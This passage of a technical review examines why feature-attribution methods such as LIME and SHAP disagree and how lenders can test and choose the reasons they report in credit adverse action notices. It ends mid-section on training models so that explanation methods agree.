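Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the attribution values could not be compared directly, because a LIME slope and a Shapley value are different quantities. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

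The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and, by their count, eight models. The methods were LIME, integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values for any model), and three simpler gradient methods. The plain gradient measures how fast the output rises with each feature, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, and gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Two datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features of criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 features of 1,000 loan applicants. The other two datasets contained news articles and photographs.

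For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, partly because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. Random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. For both logistic regression and the neural network, rank agreement was lower whether the researchers compared the top quarter, half, three quarters or all of the features. They suggest this is because German Credit has more features, which give the methods more ways to differ, so the result doesn't show that credit decisions are especially hard to explain. The German Credit models were also weak. They classified 69% to 75% of test applicants correctly, about as well as always predicting "good"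 would do, since about 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good risks. On a lender's own model, the methods could agree more than they did here, or less.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 researchers and practitioners to compare explanations of COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, they showed participants the explanations for the defendant whose two rankings correlated best, but in 68% of responses, participants still judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose which explanation to rely on, participants favored Kernel SHAP and rarely picked gradient × input. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

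Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used a personal rule, such as sticking to a favorite method; five had no way of resolving the conflict; and two would use a measure of accuracy. The paper's headline finding that 86% had no principled approach therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people, though nothing in the interviews contradicts it. Choosing by intuition seems the riskiest habit for a lender, because if the model relies on something it shouldn't, the accurate explanation may well look wrong.

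### Three sources of disagreement

These measures show how much two lists differ but not why. The differences have three main sources, and a lender can test for each by holding the others fixed.

| Source | Test | Telltale result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Rerun one method on the same model and applicant, then repeat with many more samples | The lists differ between runs, but less so with more samples |
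| Model multiplicity | Retrain the model, keep versions that are about equally accurate, and explain each one precisely | The lists differ between models but not between reruns on one model |
| Different definitions | Run both methods on the same model, exactly or with enough samples that the results stop changing | The lists still differ |

The conflict in the four-factor example comes purely from different definitions. In practice, several sources often operate together.

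### Rerunning the same explanation

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same model's decision on each test case five times, drawing a new random sample of 100 references each time. With a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers with ten features, the leading feature varied across the five runs for 67.7% of the 9,000 test borrowers. A given pair of runs disagreed on the leading feature 42.9% of the time. On German Credit, the corresponding figures were 8.1% and 4.4%.

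Using more references reduced the disagreement, as it should if sampling error is the cause. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons in which two runs had different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 references to 19% with 1,600. On a small diabetes dataset, the differences disappeared when the references included all 313 training records.

The 67.7% covers all test borrowers, so it does not estimate the rate for adverse action notices, which a lender sends only to people it refuses. Only 6.7% of borrowers in the dataset became seriously delinquent. Low-risk borrowers may have many small attributions of similar size, whose order changes easily. Rankings for high-risk applicants can also be unstable. The German Credit model gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no two of her five runs had the same top three features, and her existing credits ranked anywhere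 from second to eleventh. Her case is extreme, since the typical German Credit applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Hwang and colleagues also calculated the straight-line distance between two runs' attributions, and it almost never exceeded the threshold they derived from randomly generated attributions. With this measure alone, they could have missed the changes in ranking, because small differences in the attribution values were enough to reorder the list.

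Rerunning a method also gives a baseline for judging other comparisons. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two LIME runs with different random seeds had a rank correlation of 0.944. Sorting age into bands while keeping the seed fixed gave a correlation of 0.986 or higher, so the bands changed the ranking less than a new seed did. If the rankings from two methods differ no more than those from repeated runs of one method, the lender has no evidence that the two methods define importance differently.

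### Retraining the same model

Many models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) uses "multiplicity" for differences between such models that matter in practice, including conflicting attributions. The models' decisions can also differ. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan that one model denies and an equally accurate one would approve.

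*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) reports the most reassuring credit result. Lin and Wang trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed, and ranked 79 features by total absolute SHAP values. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among many rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.9775, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.98 between two models. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the models and second in the other four.

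Like other correlations over all features, this figure doesn't show instability that matters for a short list. One feature in the middle took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The amount paid in September was usually third or fourth but fell out of the top four in 22 of the 100 models. These rankings also describe whole models, averaged over thousands of accounts. Averaging smooths out individual changes, so one applicant's ranking may be less stable.

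In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features, and trained 25 boosted-tree models. The leading reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, and the top two reasons did for 71.8%.

This is probably close to a worst case. An applicant counts as unstable if even one of the 25 models disagrees with the rest, and the most common switch was between salary and bonus, which a lender would probably put under the same code. Rankings are unstable when features are both correlated and about equally important. Caraker and colleagues also tested a real dataset from the lender LendingClub and found no unstable pairs, even though the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age was about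 three times as important, so retraining never reversed their order.

If the difference between two features' importance has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across retrained models, the chance that a new model reverses their order is about Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the chance is 31%. The formula matched the data well when Δ/σ was at least 0.5, but it overstated the chance of a reversal at lower ratios. Once sampling error is negligible, taking more samples to explain each model would not reduce the chance of a reversal, because the models themselves differ.

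A short proof shows that a feature ranking can't always be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and free of ties. Suppose two equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change when one model replaces the other. To stay the same, it must either contradict one of the models or leave the two features tied.

The proof is sound, but its implications for a notice are narrower than Caraker and colleagues suggest. They call a report that names income as the main adverse factor a coin flip if retraining would reverse the order. But Regulation B requires the factors scored by the model that the lender used to refuse the applicant, so a reason can be accurate even if another model would have produced a different one. The instability can still make notices inconsistent, because an applicant who reapplies after the lender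 retrains its model could receive a new main reason with no change in her record.

Caraker and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of retraining from sampling error. They used a medical dataset with 435 pairs of features and counted a pair as unstable if its order reversed more than 10% of the time. With Kernel SHAP, 87% of the pairs were unstable across 20 neural networks. When they explained a single network 20 times, 11% were unstable with 50 references per run and 4% with 200. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally mattered more than resampling the references on small datasets, but resampling mattered more on their two larger ones, including Give Me Some Credit. For a lender with many loan records, resampling may therefore cause more instability than retraining.

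Changing only the seed can also make rankings look more stable than they are. Boosted-tree software may use no randomness under some settings, and Caraker and colleagues got identical rankings from 50 seeds under such settings. When they kept the seed fixed but trained on different subsets of the data, 45 pairs were unstable. A lender should resample its training data as well as change the seed.

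### Measuring different things

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), several versions of SHAP had the same top ten features on German Credit, while LIME shared only six of them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features on another credit dataset. But the two methods agreed on the order of only 20 of the 28 pairs among those eight features, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP, so a notice listing four reasons based on SHAP could easily have omitted it.

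Some of this disagreement may come from LIME's sampling error, but Krishna and colleagues mostly ruled that out in their own experiments. On the tabular data, they increased the number of samples until the results stopped changing, and on COMPAS they calculated Shapley values exactly, but the methods still disagreed.

Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and argued that it comes mainly from what the methods measure, not from differences in quality. They sort the methods into four groups:

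- The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a feature.
- Gradient × input and similar methods measure a feature's contribution relative to a built-in reference, usually zero.
- Integrated gradients and similar methods use a reference that the user chooses.
- Shapley-based methods compare the case with an average over many references.

A small example based on their simulation shows how this changes a ranking even when every calculation is correct. Suppose a score is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2, and one person has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.1. The plain gradient gives each feature 1, so they tie. Gradient × input gives 1 and 2.1, so x₂ ranks first. Integrated gradients with the averages as the reference give 1 and 0.1, so x₁ ranks first.

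This account explains a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from one pair disagreed strongly with methods from the other. The reference also matters when the method stays the same. Changing the reference changed the leading reason for 32% of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated refusals.

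Koenen and Wright go too far, however, in saying that their findings contradict the disagreement problem. They measured how each feature's attribution correlated with its true effect *across people*. In the example, gradient × input always gives x₂ 2 more than integrated gradients does, so the two methods' attributions to x₂ correlate perfectly across people. But a notice ranks the features of *one* person, and that constant difference can change which reason comes first. Quality also varied in their simulations, with gradient × input, for example, tracking nonlinear effects poorly. Their data also lacked interactions and correlated features, two main causes of conflict in credit models.

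A lender can still use the distinction to identify what it can fix. Shanklin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between errors in measuring a fixed target, which more computation can reduce, and the choice of target, which someone has to justify.

### Agreement without accuracy

Looking for reasons on which several methods or runs agree doesn't spare a lender that choice, because a procedure can be consistent and still describe something other than what the lender intended. Hwang and colleagues tried replacing the random references with 100 cluster centers, each summarizing a group of similar records. This made reruns much more consistent. But for a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of these explanations had a different top three from an explanation that used all the training records as references, compared with 6% for random samples of 100. The cluster centers had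 in effect changed the comparison group, and a lender that judged only by consistency would have preferred them.

Methods can also agree because they share an assumption. The SHAP variants that picked the same ten features on German Credit all estimate Shapley values, so their agreement is closer to a single result than to several independent ones. On an additive scorecard, Baseline Shapley, integrated gradients and single replacement agree perfectly for any reference, even a poor choice such as the maximum points. Developers can even train a model so that different methods agree about it, which further weakens agreement as evidence of accuracy.

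Disagreement is more informative when two calculations are supposed to estimate the same quantity. If two runs of Kernel SHAP with the same model, applicant and reference population give different leading reasons, at least one ranking is wrong. If they give the same leading reason, both could still be wrong. To find out, the lender has to compare the stated reasons with the model's behavior, although Shanklin and colleagues show that the criteria for this comparison can disagree too.

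## Testing whether the stated reasons are accurate

Before testing a list of reasons against a model, an examiner has to decide which behavior of the model would count against the list. If a notice names late payments and high utilization, she could check whether the model also refuses other applicants with the same late payments and utilization. She could also improve those two features in the applicant's file and see how far the predicted risk falls. Researchers at FinRegLab and Stanford tried both approaches on commercial tools.

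### Nine tools and 3,000 refusals

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. They trained four models to predict serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a charge-off within two years. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. The two complex ones, an XGBoost tree ensemble and a larger neural network, used all 652. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the complex models scored the defaulter as riskier 86% to 87% of the time, compared with 80% to 82% for the simple models.

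The team set the cutoff at a 10% probability of default and drew 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would refuse. For each applicant and model, a tool had to name four features that drove the refusal. Five technology companies submitted lists, and the team added four from open-source software, which made nine tools of three types:

- Four tools ranked features by their SHAP values and kept the largest positive ones, meaning those that raised the predicted risk most.
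- Two tools ranked SHAP values by absolute size, so their lists could include features that had helped the applicant.
- Three tools used LIME.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the team compared the tools with one another and with features chosen at random. In the *nearest-neighbor test*, they matched each refused applicant with the person most similar to her on the four listed features. If the model approved that person, something outside the list must have mattered. In the *perturbation test*, they changed those four features for each refused applicant and scored her again. If the list was good, her predicted risk should drop a lot.

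The team moved each numerical feature by one standard deviation in the favorable direction, but never beyond the lowest or highest value in the data. The tools' output included the favorable direction for the features they listed. The team flipped every yes-or-no feature and changed every categorical feature to another category at random, even if this made the applicant look worse. Results were similar in a version that left a feature alone when a change would hurt the applicant's chances.

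| Model | Result | SHAP, largest positive values | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models | Nearest neighbors approved | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| | Change in probability of default, percentage points | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| | Refusals reversed by the changes | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression | Nearest neighbors approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| | Change in probability of default, percentage points | −7 | −12 | +1 |
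| | Refusals reversed by the changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, the tools that kept the largest positive SHAP values did best on both tests. They also beat a harder benchmark, in which the team replaced each listed feature with the one most closely correlated with it. LIME beat that benchmark only 56% of the time, and changing the features it listed slightly raised the predicted risk on average.

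The sorting rule mattered about as much as the attribution method. The reported averages imply that the model approved roughly 19% of nearest neighbors when a tool sorted SHAP values by absolute size, compared with 4% when the tool kept only the largest positive values. A lender with good attributions can therefore still produce a poor list of reasons if it doesn't drop the features that favor the applicant.

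### What the two tests reward

On the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the nearest-neighbors test and LIME did better on the perturbation test. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME benefits because it fits a linear approximation to a model that is already nearly linear. The size of the perturbation probably contributes too. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the log-odds per standard deviation and the applicant is half a standard deviation worse than average on it, while another adds 1 and she is three standard deviations worse. Their Shapley values are 1 and 3, so SHAP ranks the second feature first. Improving each by one standard deviation lowers the log-odds by 2 and 1, so the perturbation test favors a list that includes the first. Changing each feature by one standard deviation therefore favors a method that measures slopes, even though the second feature accounts for more of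 the gap between this applicant and the average.

The nearest-neighbor test has a different weakness. If a model scores only utilization, but people with late payments usually have high utilization too, a list that names late payments can still pass, because the matched applicants will mostly have high utilization and the model will refuse them. The perturbation test would catch this mistake, because changing the late payments would not affect the score. A notice may state only factors that the system scored, so passing the nearest-neighbor test alone is not enough.

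Even the best list reversed only 15% of refusals on the complex models, partly because many applicants were far from the cutoff and partly because four features out of 652 carry little weight. On the models the companies built themselves, the figure ranged from 11% to 38%. A factor can be a principal reason without being enough to reverse the decision, so these low figures do not show that the lists were wrong.

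The study also shows that more than one list can pass the tests. On the complex models, two tools that both kept the largest positive SHAP values shared an average of only 1.8 of their four features, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. For two LIME tools, the averages were 0.3 and 1.1, respectively. Grouping features by the kind of information they contain raised the agreement between the SHAP tools on complex models to 2.25. When the same SHAP tool explained the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, its two lists overlapped by 30%. The two models may rely on different features, so the limited overlap is not necessarily a fault.

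For the usability test, the companies had to find changes, preferably four or fewer, that could get each applicant approved within a year. Their suggestions worked for 80% of applicants on the logistic regression, with an average of 8 changes each, but for only 36% on XGBoost, with an average of 62. The most successful tool on XGBoost reached 98% by proposing 235 changes per applicant. Many proposals were also unrealistic. On the larger neural network, 43% of the changes went beyond anything the team had observed over a year. About a third of applicants received a path to approval that shared no feature with the reasons the same company had given for the refusal. A tool that identifies the reasons for a refusal well may therefore still suggest poor ways to get approved.

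The team can conclude that some tools beat random and correlated features, but not that the four listed features were the most important ones. The credit bureau also required the team to hide the names of some features from the companies, so the study did not test the step from features to reason codes, where a lender can lose or distort much of the information.

Blattner and colleagues knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools for lending rules. FinRegLab followed their study with a policy report in December 2023, which discusses how to produce reliable descriptions of a model for notices, and a framework for lenders in 2026. Zest AI, one of the companies in the study, later announced that its own experiment had validated its explanations. Shanklin and colleagues left other proposals for generating denial codes, including *Explaining Denials* by Krivorotov and Richey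 (2022), out of their analysis because those proposals give less detail about their procedures.

### Tests with a known answer

One way to supply the missing ground truth is to test a method on a model whose reasons are already known. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) does this with NeuroDecision, a commercial neural network that returns reason codes along with its score. It compares these codes with those from a logistic regression fitted as a proxy, and argues that the proxy's codes do not comply with the rules for credit scoring. The comparison supports the general case against proxies, but it assumes that the network's own codes are correct. Those codes also depend on a rule for ranking the nonlinear network's factors, as any other explanation would.

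A simulated model avoids that assumption because the researcher writes the formula. Frye and colleagues' outliers were a good test of this kind, since a model that detected them perfectly had to rely on five particular features. A known formula can show that the model never used a stated reason, but it is not enough to rank factors that act jointly until someone has said what the ranking means. The formula of the four-factor model, 3d + 2.5q + 4hu, is completely known, and there is still a dispute over whether short history should be given 2 or 4.

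It also matters whether the known answer is about the model or the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on suppressors, which are variables that have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model by canceling noise in another variable. Suppose a reported card balance is the sum of lasting debt and seasonal spending, and only lasting debt predicts default. A good model subtracts seasonal spending from the balance. If an applicant's lasting debt is 2 units above average and her seasonal spending is 1 unit below, her balance is 1 unit above. The model adds 2 to her log-odds of default, and a comparison with the average applicant attributes 1 of that to her balance and 1 to her low seasonal spending.

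The attribution assigns half of the gap to seasonal spending, which is unrelated to default. Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that do this. They consider it a serious failing, and it is one if the reader wants to know what makes borrowers risky. It is less clearly an error in an adverse action notice, because the model did use seasonal spending to compute the score. But it limits how well attributions can reveal a bad decision. An examiner who sees "low seasonal spending" on a notice might conclude that the model is broken, even though subtracting seasonal spending makes the prediction accurate.

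### Three criteria, two explanations

Computer scientists call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves on a given input. Of the many measures of faithfulness they have proposed, three common ones are easy to apply to the four-factor applicant. Let s be the model's score, x the applicant, φ the attributions and R the set of listed factors.

- **Infidelity** is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over a chosen set of changes I to the input. It compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the change that actually occurs. Lower is better.
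- **Sufficiency** is s(x) − s(x with only R kept). If the listed factors are enough to support the score, little is lost by removing everything else. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) − s(x with R removed). If the score depends on the listed factors, removing them should lower it a lot. Higher is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from research on text, where removal means deleting words and the score is a probability. For the applicant, removing a factor can mean setting it to the reference's value, and the score can be the log-odds. The table assumes that infidelity is measured by changing one factor at a time.

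| | Baseline Shapley | Single replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions to delinquency, inquiries, short history, high utilization | 3, 2.5, 2, 2 | 3, 2.5, 4, 4 |
| Two listed reasons | Delinquency, inquiries | Short history, high utilization |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 2 | **0** |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | **4** | 5.5 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | **5.5** | 4 |

Single replacement scores better on infidelity because infidelity is based on the same changes that single replacement measures. Baseline Shapley scores better on the other two criteria because delinquency and inquiries together account for 5.5 of the 9.5, while the other pair accounts for only 4.

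Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also disagree, as they do for two possible notices in the version of the model where either a short history or high utilization triggers the penalty of 4. The first notice lists delinquency and short history. Keeping only these two preserves 7 of the 9.5, so its sufficiency is 2.5, but removing them lowers the score by only 3, its comprehensiveness, because high utilization still triggers the penalty. The second notice lists short history and high utilization. Its sufficiency is worse, at 5.5, but its comprehensiveness is better, at 4. When either of two faults can trigger a penalty, keeping one is enough to preserve the penalty, but both must be removed to eliminate it.

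Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with one model of four yes-or-no features and three explanations, where a different explanation does best on each of the three criteria. The model's score never falls when a feature is switched on, so the conflict does not depend on the model behaving strangely.

### Choosing a test and defending the choice

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. The criteria agree that an explanation should be true of the model, but a list of factors does not fix what it claims. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on these two factors, or that they would have been enough to cause it. In their account, an accuracy test has to specify three things:

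- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to score
- the criterion for judging the model's response to each one
- the rule for aggregating the judgments into one number

They rewrite eight published measures in this form, without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The differences are then visible as choices.

Changing the comparisons can reverse a result even when the model and the explanations stay the same. In the table, infidelity was 2 for Baseline Shapley and 0 for single replacement when only one factor changed at a time. If the test changes every pair of factors, both methods score about 2.7. If it changes three at a time, Baseline Shapley scores 2 and single replacement scores 8, because single replacement counts the joint penalty twice in half of the comparisons.

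The aggregation rule also matters. One published measure correlates the predicted changes in score with the actual changes. Doubling every attribution doubles the predicted changes but leaves the correlation the same. This is harmless if the lender uses the attributions only to rank factors, but not if it reports their sizes.

Shanklin and colleagues want each choice to be justified by how the explanation is used. They distinguish explanatory grounds (what the explanation should account for), institutional grounds (the rules about what it must contain) and normative grounds (the purposes it serves). They apply these to the Wells Fargo procedure for adverse action notices.

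All three grounds support a reference near the approval cutoff. The notice has to explain a refusal, comment 5 lists the near-cutoff group as a basis for comparison, and a comparison with people who barely passed shows the applicant where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrated it with a favorable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The institutional ground, comment 5, is the weakest of the three because it also permits a comparison with all applicants, so a near-cutoff reference isn't required.

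When factors interact, the explanatory case for dividing their joint effects conflicts with the aim of helping applicants find errors. Shanklin and colleagues don't resolve this conflict, and they leave the choice of criterion and aggregation rule to later work. Their framework is therefore not a complete test, but a lender can use it to see which parts of an existing test need a defense. The one-standard-deviation steps in the FinRegLab study, for example, are unrelated to the standard for approval. A lender could repeat the perturbation test and move each listed factor to its value among applicants near the cutoff.

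### An impossibility theorem

Some uses of an attribution fail no matter how carefully the lender chooses the test. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who sees a feature's attribution and wants to infer how the model would respond if that feature changed somewhat, such as whether lowering an applicant's utilization a little would reduce or increase her predicted risk.

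The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete (the attributions add up to the gap) and linear. This includes SHAP and integrated gradients but not single replacement. The linearity condition applies only to models that are sums of separate functions of each feature, and it requires each feature's attribution to depend only on that feature's own function.

There are two assumptions:

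1. The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and at least some of the references lie outside the range of changes in question.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain models that behave in either of the two ways near the applicant and follow simple piecewise-linear paths elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Now take any rule for deciding between the two behaviors from the attribution. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with one behavior, that it identifies that behavior correctly. Its specificity is the same for the other behavior. The theorem states that

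specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 50% on both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof works by bending the model where the user is not looking. Suppose the score depends only on utilization, the applicant is at 80%, and the reference is at 30%. Completeness forces the attribution to equal the difference between the scores at these two points. Three models can share that difference and behave differently in between:

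| Model | Path of the log-odds from 30% to 80% utilization | Attribution | Effect of lowering utilization from 80% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rises evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Peaked | Rises to 1.5 at 70%, then falls to 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Flat | Rises to 1 at 70%, then stays there | 1 | 0 |

A rule based only on the attribution must give the same answer for all three models. If that answer is to lower utilization, it is right for the steady model and wrong for the peaked one. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works in models with many features, for any attribution and any behavior near the applicant, and that infinitely many such models exist.

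A monotonic constraint on utilization excludes the peaked model, so a lender that uses this constraint knows that lowering utilization can't hurt the applicant. The lender knows this from the constraint, not from the attribution. The constraint doesn't exclude the flat model, so the applicant could still pay down 5 points of utilization and gain nothing.

The attribution of 1 is still correct under the theorem, because in all three models utilization accounts for exactly 1 unit of the gap between the applicant and the reference. A notice can therefore be accurate in giving utilization as a reason for this gap, but the attribution doesn't support the inference that a small reduction in utilization would help. The theorem applies to one model at a time, with an exact attribution, whereas the impossibility proof by Caraker and colleagues concerns rankings that must stay the same across equally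 good models.

### How often the inference fails in practice

A worst-case theorem gives little information about typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behavior. For a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the model's slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, including one on credit approvals, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the attributions to try to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

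LIME did well here but poorly on the complex models in the FinRegLab study, perhaps because the tests differed. Bilodeau and colleagues tested small changes near the applicant, which LIME is designed to describe, and did not require any method to choose four features out of hundreds.

Their experiment also puts SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. The researchers predicted that raising a feature would raise the output whenever its attribution exceeded some threshold. That rule can fail even when the model is linear. If the log-odds are 2u and the average utilization is 50%, an applicant at 30% gets an attribution of −0.4, since her low utilization helps her. Under the rule, the negative sign means that higher utilization would lower her risk, which is false. Anyone who also checked that she is below the average would get the direction right. This probably helps explain why they found that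 integrated gradients usually did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average. Nobody is below the minimum, so the sign is no longer misleading. The theorem is unaffected, because it covers every possible rule for a given applicant and reference.

### Asking the model directly

A lender can find out what happens at 75% utilization by changing the entry to 75% and running the model. One run is enough to tell the steady, peaked and flat models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this brute-force approach whenever the question is precise enough, and they prove how well it works for one task, detecting whether the model responds to a feature within a given range.

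The guarantee requires a limit on how steep the model can be. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of the feature, the range has width δ, and the lender wants to detect any response of at least ε. It scores n randomly chosen values in the range and concludes that the model is sensitive if the output responds. This test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with a probability of at least

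1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 5, the range covers 20 points of utilization (δ = 0.2), and the lender cares about responses of 0.1 or more, each run has a 20% chance of finding one. The chance rises to 89% with ten runs and 99% with 20. A lender that owns the model can easily do this many runs.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. In one of the paper's examples, with ten features and a smooth model, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The guarantee also fails for a tree ensemble, because its score jumps at the boundaries between leaves and so no limit L exists. For a tree ensemble, the lender can use those boundaries to choose the runs. With the other features fixed, the score changes only when utilization crosses one of a finite number of thresholds, so one run between each pair of neighboring thresholds covers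 every possible response to utilization alone.

Querying the model directly can settle many disputes about a notice. Queries show whether the model responds to a listed factor for this applicant, how much her score would change if the bureau corrected one entry, and whether matching the near-cutoff group on all the listed factors would have been enough for approval. For the four-factor applicant, running the model 16 times gives the score for every combination of her values and the reference's. Baseline Shapley and single replacement can both be calculated from these scores, so the two sides can agree on all of them and still name different principal reasons.

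## Deciding what to report when disagreement remains

A lender that has two defensible lists of reasons for one notice has to pick a list, combine the two, or change the model. Each option has supporters, but the notice's legal purpose rules out more of these options than a reader of the technical literature would expect.

### Fixing the question in advance

The simplest response is to decide what "principal" means before computing any attributions, and then use the method that measures it. A lender that wants to account for the whole gap could use Baseline Shapley, while one that mainly wants applicants to catch errors could use single replacement. Sarpong and Commey support this approach, arguing that comparing methods is informative only if they share an output, a reference and a rule for absent features.

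With a fixed question, the lender ranks every applicant's reasons in the same way, an examiner can repeat the calculation, and nobody can switch methods after seeing the lists. However, the choice of question is hard to defend. Shanklin and colleagues found good reasons to use a reference near the approval cutoff, but conflicting reasons for how to treat interactions. If the lender picks the wrong question, it will make the same mistake for every applicant, and that consistency may make the mistake harder to notice.

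A lender with two purposes can run a separate calculation for each. It could rank the four-factor applicant's reasons by Baseline Shapley and list delinquency and inquiries. It could also ask her to check the utilization figure, because single replacement shows that an error there would change her score by 4.

### Averaging and voting

Many researchers prefer to combine the methods. The table shows the average of the two sets of attributions for the four-factor applicant, first using the original values and then using each method's values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

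| | Delinquency | Inquiries | Short history | High utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Single replacement | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average, original values | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average, rescaled values | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging the original values produces a three-way tie, while averaging the rescaled ones puts delinquency clearly first. A two-reason notice based on the rescaled average would list delinquency with either short history or high utilization, a pair that neither method chose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* combined SHAP and LIME in this way, then criticized its own procedure because averaging two rankings with different orders yields a third that is "not the consensus of anything". It recommends taking either the features on both methods' top lists or those on at least one instead.

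Opposite signs cause another problem. If two methods score a feature +0.3 and −0.3, the average is zero. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because averaging penalizes strong disagreement about direction. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) counts it as a flaw, because the feature vanishes even though every method found it relevant, and proposes a weighted combination that lowers the feature's score without erasing it. Neither the plain average nor the weighted combination is satisfactory for a notice. A lender that doesn't know whether a factor hurt the applicant should find out why the signs differ, perhaps by changing the factor's value and scoring her again. *Beyond single-model XAI* also averages explanations of three different models, which would be wrong for a notice because only one of them produced the refusal.

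*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) optimizes the weights to make the combination more robust and more faithful to the model. But someone must first choose how to measure faithfulness, and that choice can change which reasons are reported. Suppose the lender chooses weights for Baseline Shapley and single replacement that minimize infidelity. If the infidelity test changes one factor at a time, single replacement gets all the weight, and the notice lists short history and high utilization. If the test changes three at a time, the best weights are 80% for Baseline Shapley and 20% for single replacement, and the notice lists delinquency and inquiries.

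Voting has a different weakness. Suppose three methods rank three factors as follows:

- delinquency, utilization, history
- utilization, history, delinquency
- history, delinquency, utilization

Two of the three methods rank delinquency above utilization, two rank utilization above history, and two rank history above delinquency. Majority voting therefore produces no top reason. The result also depends on which methods are included, since three variants of SHAP can form a majority against LIME without adding much independent evidence.

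Averaging makes sense when the calculations estimate the same quantity. Ten runs of Kernel SHAP with the same model, applicant and reference population differ only by sampling error, so their average is more accurate than a typical single run.

### Training a model so that the methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, left the methods alone and changed the model. They trained neural networks to minimize

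(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The disagreement term falls as the attributions from plain gradients and integrated gradients become more correlated, in both values and rankings. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1, where 0 is ordinary training.

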